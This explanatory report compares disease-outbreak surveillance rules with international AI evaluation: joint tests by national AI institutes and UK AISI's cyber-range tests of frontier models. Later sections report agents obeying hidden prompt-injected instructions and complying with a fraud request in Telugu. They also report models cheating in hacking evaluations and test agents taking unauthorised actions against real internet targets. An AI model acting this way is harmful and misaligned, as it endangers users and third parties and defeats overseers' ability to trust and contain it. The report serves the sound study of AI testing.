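Governments amended the Regulations in June 2024, and for most countries the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. They created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an international emergency must come from a communicable disease and meet four conditions together:

- wide geographical spread, or a high risk of it;
- health systems that cannot cope, or may soon be unable to;
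- substantial social or economic disruption, or a high risk of it;
- a need for rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

Tedros found that the Ebola outbreak did not meet this standard.

Annex 2 now mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, an obvious reference to COVID-19. Several verbs became slightly stronger. The text now says that WHO "should", rather than "may", share information about a government that refuses help, and that a government without enough information to complete the test "should" consult WHO. A new committee of all member countries, which the text requires to be "non-punitive", supports implementation.

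Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, credits the United States with starting the amendment process. The United States then formally rejected the amendments, and South Centre (2025) reports that a few other countries did too, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty. The amendments do not bind the countries that rejected them.

### Finding outbreaks in the news

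Much of the event-based surveillance behind these alerts starts with ordinary news. One of the oldest examples is ProMED, an email service founded in 1994. Its specialists read local media and tips from subscribers, add their comments and send the reports to anyone who signs up. On 10 February 2003, ProMED carried a reader's question about rumoured deaths in the Chinese city of Guangzhou, a day before China's health ministry told WHO about the outbreak of what became known as SARS.

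WHO's own system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, does this on a larger scale. Software collects and sorts online reports, and analysts decide which ones to pursue. WHO reports that the system now supports more than 110 countries and that a major update added AI tools.

If analysts set the alert threshold too low, false alarms overwhelm them, and if they set it too high, they miss real outbreaks. Several websites repeating one mistaken story can also look like independent confirmation. Even a correct signal may not lead to action. Yang, Shan and colleagues, in *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases*, blame bureaucratic friction and a lack of political will for many missed chances to act. In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, some of the evidence was public but proved more useful afterwards, when experts used social media posts to reconstruct how the virus had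 spread after 5 May.

### The 7-1-7 target

The treaty's deadlines cover reporting, so a country can meet them all and still discover an outbreak months late. In 2021 the health organisation Resolve to Save Lives proposed a broader target, 7-1-7. Under this target, a country should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible public health authority within 1 day, and complete the early response within another 7. *Strengthening Outbreak Detection in Africa to Achieve the 7-1-7 Global Framework* (Jean Louis, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports that WHO has built the target into its guidance for reviewing outbreaks.

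The definitions matter here. For a disease that is not normally present, emergence is the day the first known patient had symptoms. Detection is the day any source first records the event. Notification means telling the domestic authority, so it is a different step from telling WHO. The early response consists of seven actions:

- starting an investigation;
- analysing the outbreak's severity and risk factors;
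- confirming the cause in a laboratory;
- starting treatment and infection control in health facilities;
- starting countermeasures in the community;
- informing the public;
- setting up coordination.

In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers all 1,435 events in Thailand that met the national criteria between January 2024 and June 2025.

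| Target | Five countries, 2018–22 | Thailand, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Notification within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Early response within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| All three | 27% | 50% |

Thailand did fairly well on each step but met the full target only half of the time, roughly as expected if the steps failed independently (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83 ≈ 0.52). The two columns are not directly comparable, because Thailand counted every event that qualified, while the other five countries chose serious events for which they had data.

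The median time to detection in the five countries was 6 days, but the range was 0 to 157. Diseases carried by insects and other vectors took a median of 38 days. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. The response figures may look somewhat better than they should, because where the date of an action was missing, the researchers used the latest date they had. Bochner and colleagues conclude that the target is achievable, although nearly three quarters of the events they studied missed it. Several of them work for the organisation that proposed the target.

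Long delays also preceded some of the worst epidemics. According to Jean Louis and colleagues, three months passed between the first case in the West African Ebola epidemic and the identification of the virus.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019 ProMED circulated a Chinese news report about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, and WHO's open-source system picked it up the next day. WHO asked China for information on 1 January 2020 and received a substantive answer on 3 January, later than the 24 hours the International Health Regulations allow. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. Tedros, WHO's Director-General, declared one on 30 January.

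An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former heads of government of New Zealand and Liberia, reviewed these events for WHO's member states in 2021. It concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, about a week earlier than it did. It was at least as critical of the weeks that followed, when many governments did little until cases mounted at home, and it called February 2020 a lost month. By that account, the slow response to the declaration wasted more time than the delay in making it.

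The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about a dangerous outbreak without the government's approval, and to send investigators at short notice. The 2024 amendments grant neither power. WHO must still ask the government to verify an unofficial report before acting on it, and it can offer help on site but cannot insist on it.

### The disincentive to report

In November 2021 South African scientists found a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus, and their government reported it to WHO on 24 November, as the treaty requires. WHO named the variant Omicron two days later. By then Britain had announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and the United States, the European Union and others soon followed, against WHO's advice. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported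 it. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for good science.

Under the treaty, such restrictions must not be stricter than a reasonably available alternative. A country that seriously disrupts travel must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours, and WHO can ask it to reconsider. The country must also review the measure within three months, but Britain and the United States had both lifted their Omicron bans by the end of December, before a review was due. The treaty provides no penalty for an unjustified ban, and binding arbitration is available only between states that have accepted it.

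A government that expects travel restrictions may prefer not to report an outbreak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that restrictions would cost a country 100 million dollars and follow three in four reports. Reporting has an expected cost of 75 million. If an unreported outbreak has a one in two chance of becoming known anyway, and would then cost 120 million because other governments are angry as well, silence has an expected cost of 60 million and looks cheaper. If the chance of exposure rises to four in five, silence has an expected cost of 96 million and the government should report. It should also report if the chance of exposure stays at one in two but restrictions follow only half of all reports, because the expected cost of reporting falls to 50 million.

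Defenders of the present system can point out that a government hiding an outbreak is now much more likely to be exposed. Foreign laboratories test travellers, while journalists and doctors post online, and WHO can act on what they find. An outbreak in a remote place with few laboratories is harder to detect and may go unnoticed for months even if nobody tries to hide it.

Governments that close their borders reply that they owe their citizens some caution while the facts are unclear. A travel ban can delay a virus's arrival, and a delay of a few weeks may be worthwhile if the country uses it to prepare. But banning travel from a handful of countries does little once the virus is circulating elsewhere, as Omicron already was.

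Others doubt that concealment explains much of the delay. In the five-country study, the usual problems were missed diagnoses, failures to pass on reports and poor communications. But government officials identified these obstacles themselves and were unlikely to list a cover-up, which weakens the evidence. The study also timed notification inside each country, where the threat of foreign bans matters less. In Thailand, none of the events in hotels met the full 7-1-7 target. This may hint at a commercial motive, since hotels lose guests when they report an outbreak, but it is weak evidence because guests also leave before anyone can trace them.

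The disincentive to report is probably real, but its size is unknown and hard to measure because successful concealment leaves no record. South Africa reported despite the risk, and the DRC and Uganda both announced their Ebola cases on the day of confirmation. WHO publicly thanked the two governments for their "frankness", according to Eastern Mirror. Some countries imposed broad travel restrictions anyway. Orlando Advocate's *Ebola treatment capacity expands in DR Congo as WHO issues new guidelines* reports that Tedros called this "an unnecessary overreaction".

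The Pandemic Agreement's annex on sharing benefits would offer a more tangible reward, but governments were still negotiating it in September 2026, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026).

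## The international network of AI institutes and its joint tests

Health authorities can compare outbreak reports from different countries because their laboratories largely agree on how to test for a disease. Governments began working towards something similar for AI in 2024. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May, a group of them issued a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science, and on 21 November their technical institutes met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists the same ten members that the Network had in July 2026. Kenya is the only African member, and neither China nor India belongs.

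In December 2025, the month its members met in San Diego, the Network took its present name, which drops the word "safety". UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the new focus as strengthening the science behind AI evaluation. The Network's joint tests had been about methods from the start, so its work probably changed less than the new name suggests. The United Kingdom became coordinator for 2026, tasked with turning what members had learned into detailed guidance. The published description of that role gives the coordinator no power to assign tests or obtain models.

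### One model in three laboratories

The first joint exercise took place just before the launch, in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public sets of questions. They knew that some of these were probably too easy to reveal much about the model. They wanted to learn how to run a test jointly, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* records how far apart their first results were:

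| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompt used for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. When the scores disagreed, the teams exchanged code and read the transcripts together. They found that the scores differed because their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and because they had set different limits on answer length. A model that solves a problem but runs out of space,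 or writes the solution in a format the program doesn't recognise, gets no mark.

After the correction, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about 60% of the errors it had first recorded came from the setup, not the model. The margins in the table would not have revealed this problem, because they are about the size expected from chance in a test of 1,319 questions and don't account for mistakes in the code. The original gap between Singapore and the United States was more than ten times as large as these margins.

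SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions whose answers are not in the text, to see whether the model invents an answer. The F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it contains). If the right answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "physicist Marie Curie", precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. A correct but wordy answer therefore loses points, and detailed instructions can raise the score without the model understanding the text any better.

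This time the scores differed because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts and the American team had spent extra time improving its own, not because anyone had made a mistake. The spread of more than nine points shows how much a tester's effort affects the score. A surveillance system that received 73.3 from one laboratory in spring and 82.7 from another in autumn could easily report progress where there was none.

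Only the American institute ran the third test, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may explain part of the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers, and the next exercise was about languages.

### Ten languages and five kinds of harm

The members presented the second exercise in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model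 out of its safety rules). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Other members translated prompts and graded answers in languages their staff spoke. Japan and Australia also repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing setups.

Another language model graded every answer first, and then people graded it again. If the two grades differed, the human grade counted. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues name the models but do not say which score belongs to which. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, though within about 10 to 15 points. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. On privacy, results were worse in English than in several other languages.

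The automatic judge's ratings differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. It often misjudged answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. These disagreements are as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure, so the automatic ratings alone could not have established whether a model was less safe in Japanese than in English.

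For human graders, the problem was that what counted as a harmful answer depended on their country. One prompt given to Canada's team, which handled Cantonese, was about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The team pointed out that under Canadian law the copyright had expired in 2016. Influenza laboratories don't have this problem, because H3N2 is the same virus in every country.

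### Agents that leak, cheat and hack

By the third exercise, in July 2025, the members had turned to testing AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States is not on this list or the one for the second exercise, although the hacking tests used software that the American institute had written.

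Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It ran two unnamed models, A and B, as agents through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that no real money or data could move. In 93 tasks the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In 38 the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent had to ignore the instruction and still do the job. The other 25 were ordinary requests that carried a hidden risk, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

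Model A passed about 46% of tasks on average across languages, and Model B about 23%. These low pass rates overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks for these reasons.

Incompetence can also make a model look safe. Model B passed tests for leaking sensitive information more often in Farsi than in English, and Canada's team suspected this was only because it was worse at following hidden instructions written in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. The more familiar weakness appeared in Telugu. Both models refused in English to pose as a phone company's employee and send a customer a fake link for changing a payment PIN, but they complied when asked in Telugu.

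Graders again disagreed, even when all of them were human. Singapore had run the English tasks once, and Australia, Japan and South Korea checked the grades. For Model B on the 25 ordinary requests, Australia reported a pass rate of 12% (three passes) and Japan reported 28% (seven). Japan's team cautions that its model labels may not match those in the main report, but most of its other English figures are so close to Australia's that they almost certainly describe the same models. Seah and colleagues mention that some graders forced every answer into pass or fail while others more readily marked answers as not assessable, which may explain part of the difference. The two automatic judges disagreed with the human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks, more often than in the previous exercise, and were too lenient in most languages.

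The British institute led the cybersecurity part. It ran the tests together with the EU AI Office and Australia, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The tests were "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text by breaking a code or exploiting a weakness in a program. Two open-weight models, E and F, tried each puzzle ten times. With the standard prompt, Model E solved 67.5% of the easier set, called Intercode, and Model F 56.5%. On the harder Cybench they solved about 10% and 8%. Such scores are of little use for judging the models of late 2026, but the exercise also produced evidence on what makes a hacking test unreliable:

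- *Chance.* Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others. If a model has an even chance at a puzzle, two laboratories that each run it once will disagree half of the time without either having made an error. More attempts helped, but beyond five the gain was small.
- *Faulty tests.* One puzzle directed the agent to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was really "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. Keyword searches found signs of problems in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.
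- *Misleading limits.* Model E used up its allowance of text in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, so a larger allowance looked like the obvious remedy. The testers doubled it and the model solved hardly any more puzzles.

The published findings contradict each other on one point. The testers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the results section, higher temperatures hurt Model E and barely affected Model F. The list of key findings at the end reverses the two models, as does UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the web summary that more people will read. The error probably did no harm because both models are anonymous, but a swapped label could matter a great deal in a shared database that officials used to make decisions.

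### From shared lessons to written guidance

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement. Evaluators should fix the purpose of a test in advance and report enough for others to repeat it. They should choose settings based on whether they want to measure a model's best or everyday performance. They should also check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, and report each test separately, with a summary that non-specialists can follow. The last two points concern validity (including estimates of uncertainty and realistic conditions) and attention to different languages and cultures.

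Most of this is ordinary good science, and it is hard to imagine a member objecting. The five questions that stayed open are more revealing:

- whether a test needs an explicit theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm;
- what evaluators should do first when money and time are short;
- which information they should share and which they should keep back;
- how flexible a common report template should be;
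- how to test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them.

A surveillance network could postpone the first question for some time, but laboratories must settle the questions about sharing and templates before they can pool results.

Three members published their own answers in July 2026, when the Network met in Seoul. As the AI Security Institute summarises them, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about details that would help someone build a weapon, attack a computer system or get around a model's safeguards. Singapore's institute examines how to test whole systems under realistic conditions. The French institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask which decision a test will inform, and what result would change it, before they spend money on anything elaborate. This advice is sensible, but the Network's own exercises would not have met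 that standard, because no decision about any model depended on them.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, at the time of the Seoul meeting. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning outside testers who mostly use existing tests and have a program grade the answers. Its most concrete rule concerns elicitation, which means finding prompts and settings that bring out what a model can do. A tester who tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score will overstate the model's ability. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80% for trying out prompts and settings, and 20 to 30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

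This protection makes the final score less precise. A benchmark of 100 questions would leave about 25 for the final score. If the model gets half of them right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or 10 percentage points, compared with 5 points on all 100. A real improvement from one model version to the next could easily go unnoticed. The percentages are only a starting point, and according to the guidance, a very large benchmark doesn't need such a big share for tuning.

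Other requirements read like a response to the three exercises. Evaluators should:

- record the model version, the provider that runs it, the exact version of the test code and all settings, including reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on;
- keep complete logs of the tested model and of the automatic judge;
- start with small trial runs, then run each question several times and report the uncertainty;
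- compare the judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample;
- search transcripts for cheating, such as looking up the answers online, and for signs that the model has noticed it is being tested.

A laboratory that followed the first of these would supply nearly everything a second laboratory needs to use its result. The last is harder to satisfy because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the guidance describes measuring this as an unsolved research problem. The guidance also advises testers to compare their early results with the developer's published scores, in case a faulty setup has weakened the model. This would catch errors like the one in Singapore's first GSM8K run, but testers may look harder for errors when their score is lower than the developer's than when the two agree.

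All of this is voluntary, and the guidance does not cover much of what worries governments most. It excludes tests of safeguards, of how a model tends to behave, and of how much a model helps a person carry out a harmful task. It also excludes agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them. The Network has named agents as the priority for its next guidance.

### What the United States wants from the Network

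The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network and says CAISI takes part to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also says CAISI will continue to advocate for US interests.

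CAISI still influences the network's work, although it is absent from the published lists for two exercises. It hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST notes that the consensus reached there reflects much of CAISI's own work, including its draft guidelines for automated tests. The July guidance builds on the same draft and refers readers to it repeatedly. Other members have benefited because the American draft is detailed and they did not have to write their own.

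The American aims limit what the Network can become. The Commerce Secretary has charged CAISI with helping industry develop voluntary standards, which falls short of supporting an international right to inspect models. The United States also wants to counter authoritarian influence, so it is unlikely to welcome China, and without China the Network would monitor only part of the frontier.

### The Network measured against the six steps

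The joint exercises closely resemble proficiency tests for medical laboratories, in which an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories and checks whether they report the same result. Good disease surveillance depends on such tests, but they don't show which diseases are spreading. The Network's members viewed their exercises similarly. The main aim of the third exercise was to improve testing methods, not to rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

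The Network has worked mainly on testing and pooling, the third and fourth of the six steps from case to alarm. It has no reference laboratory, though Singapore came closest by running most of the language and fraud tests itself and writing the grading guides for everyone else. Central testing removes differences between laboratories, but nobody else would notice a mistake by the central laboratory, such as the one Singapore made with GSM8K. Common software helps with pooling, and the guidance recommends both Inspect, from the British institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore. But the Network publishes no running record of results that a government could consult, and it withheld the names of the models in the third exercise, so governments could do little with those results.

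The Network has much less in place for the first two steps. It has not published a capability threshold or a definition of a serious incident, so its members have no agreed definition of a case to look for. It also has no right to obtain models. Most of the models it tested were open-weight, and Llama 3.1 had been public for about three months when the first exercise began. Some members, especially UK AISI, test models before release, but under their own arrangements with developers.

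Timing is at least as serious a weakness. The Network ran three exercises in about eight months and then turned to meetings and guidance. It has announced no calendar for testing new models, although frontier models change within weeks. Influenza laboratories send in their viruses before a known date because a committee will use them to choose a vaccine. No committee needs the Network's results for a decision like this, so a late or missing test has no consequences, and members have little reason to put joint work ahead of their national tasks. The Network's published documents also list no contact who must respond to urgent findings at any hour, and no type of urgent result that a member must share with the others.

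## The UK AI Security Institute and access to new models

The Network has no reference laboratory, but its British member already does part of the job. UK AISI has tested the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023, and several other national institutes use its testing software, Inspect. A Bloomberg report republished by NDTV Profit describes the institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. But other laboratories are not required to check their results against UK AISI's. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute relies on developers' goodwill for access to models and that only legislation could change this.

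### The same tasks for every model

UK AISI measures hacking ability with two kinds of test. One is a set of 96 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, including capture-the-flag puzzles like those in the Network's third exercise. The institute uses a fixed subset of 70 to compare new models with older ones. No model could solve its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

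The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an agent has to carry out a long attack by itself. In a range called The Last Ones, the agent must complete 32 steps to take over an imaginary company's network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

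In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this version finished 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

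The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company network because nobody defends it and an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Completing it therefore shows that a model can attack a small, weakly protected network once it has a way in.

### What the trend figures measure

UK AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, based on two years of tests. Its best-known trend figure for hacking is a time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The institute first estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its short tasks, having timed people on more than a third of them and relying on experts' guesses for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates to work out the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

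The last step is to fit an exponential curve through the best models at each date. In November 2025 the curve implied that the time horizon doubled every 8 months, or grew about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either curve predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

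The estimate of 4.7 months does not depend heavily on any one model, since leaving one out changes it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also fairly close to the 4.2 months that UK AISI derived for software tasks using data from METR, an American research non-profit. The shortage of hard tasks is a greater weakness. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set can no longer measure the limit of that model's abilities.

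UK AISI also limits each attempt at these tasks to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, recent models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps old and new results comparable, but the resulting trend describes models working with few tokens. The institute later found that raising the limit also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so a rising success rate needs to be checked against the transcripts.

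### Why ten attempts are too few

The older version of Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts in April, and the newer version finished 6 of 10 in May. These samples are too small to establish that the newer version was better. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, the difference is not statistically significant (two-sided p ≈ 0.37).

Suppose the two versions were equally good. They finished nine of their 20 attempts between them, and every set of nine attempts would have been equally likely to be the successful one. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine attempts out of 20. In 62,120 of these, the successes split three to six between the versions, or more unevenly. Two equally good versions would therefore produce a gap at least this large 37% of the time (62,120 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37). This figure is the two-sided p-value, which researchers conventionally want below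 0.05 before they call a difference real.

More attempts with the same success rates would give a clearer answer:

| Attempts per version | Finished attempts | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 and 6 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 6 and 12 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 9 and 18 | 0.037 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%, a laboratory needs about 42 attempts per version by the usual approximate formula, or about 49 if it uses Fisher's test. Thirty attempts per version would be enough if the results came out at exactly 30% and 60%, but results vary by chance.

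Ten attempts per model are enough to detect a very large difference. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten, while the newer Mythos Preview finished six, a difference with a p-value of about 0.01.

Other evidence suggests that the newer version of Mythos Preview was stronger, and a high p-value doesn't show that the two versions were equally good. The newer one finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one never did. That alone is weak evidence, since the p-value would be 0.21 if the older version also had ten attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined results from many hacking benchmarks and found that the version released in April was much stronger than an earlier internal one. These are probably the two versions that UK AISI tested, although the labels don't confirm this.

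Time is a bigger obstacle to running more attempts than money. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that good evaluations are taking longer while fast release cycles leave less time to run them. A full attempt at The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 cost roughly 85 dollars, so 98 attempts at that price would cost about 8,300 dollars, though a newer model may be more expensive.

The institute's answer is a program that keeps testing where the result is uncertain and stops where it is already clear. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind this method, describes a typical evaluation of 200 tasks with ten attempts each. The program could skip between 57% and 97% of the 2,000 attempts and still reach equivalent overall conclusions. It would skip fewer attempts in a close comparison, such as the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview, because the uncertainty is high.

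*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, also argues against fixed sample sizes and recommends sequential testing, which uses statistical rules designed for repeated looks at incoming data. A tester who instead calculates an ordinary p-value after every attempt, and stops the first time it falls below 0.05, will report too many differences that don't exist.

Even 49 attempts per version would only show which version is better at The Last Ones. A laboratory that wants to know which is better at hacking in general would learn more by adding ranges than by running more attempts on the same one.

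### A harder range and its short life

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected that no model released in 2026 would finish it. It simulates a company network with much better protection, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had finished the range in all 12 attempts. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra had finished it in 11 of 11 attempts, with a twelfth cut short by a technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

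This difference is far too large to be chance. If Sol had made only three attempts, the p-value against GPT-6.2 Astra would still be about 0.002. The two Astra models cannot be ranked by success rate on the range, because both succeeded on every attempt, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median successful attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

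The test conditions favoured the models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what ordinary users could do. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the range had automatic protection but no security team to respond to an attack. The institute plans to correct the error in the next version, which will again make old and new results harder to compare. This problem is milder for an influenza laboratory, which can keep using the same type of test when the virus changes.

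The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, published advice alongside the results, telling organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The institute had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. However, the public warning came about two weeks after OpenAI released the model, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

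### Test runs that reached real targets

UK AISI kept internet access switched off throughout the Zero Energy tests. It had left access on during an earlier routine hacking evaluation, when staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems on 28 July. They found that agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. This split would show that Mythos 5 was more prone to such behaviour only if both models had a similar number of runs.

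UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had deliberately given the models open internet access and disabled some of their safeguards to find out the most the models could do. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. After the discovery, the institute declared an incident and ended the tests. On 1 October it described changes to its security and acknowledged that some work remained.

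AI companies had similar accidents during their own tests in 2026, so the problem is not limited to public laboratories. An institute that tests agents with their safeguards off needs to contain them, much as a biological laboratory contains dangerous viruses. Cutting the internet connection is the obvious precaution, but it makes the test less like a real attack. Spreading such tests over ten institutes would create ten places where containment could fail.

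### The dispute over unreleased models

UK AISI can run these tests only if developers give it their models, and in 2026 the US government showed that it could interrupt that supply. It first intervened on 12 June, after officials learned of a successful jailbreak. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that the company had already launched, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards). Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, reports that Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and not universal, and that it restored access on 30 June after an agreement with the government. She describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which both sides made up rules as they went along, without an agreed set of facts.

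The June measure was a set of export restrictions. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, says the restrictions barred all foreign nationals, even those who worked for American AI companies. The European Commission replied that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners.

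Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to approved American organisations, so UK AISI did not get it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Some British officials suspected that the Americans had requested this, but nobody confirmed it at the time. The institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access to every developer's models.

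On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Mint's account of the report, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". OpenAI had given UK AISI GPT-6 Astra, so either an American review came first or the policy had exceptions.

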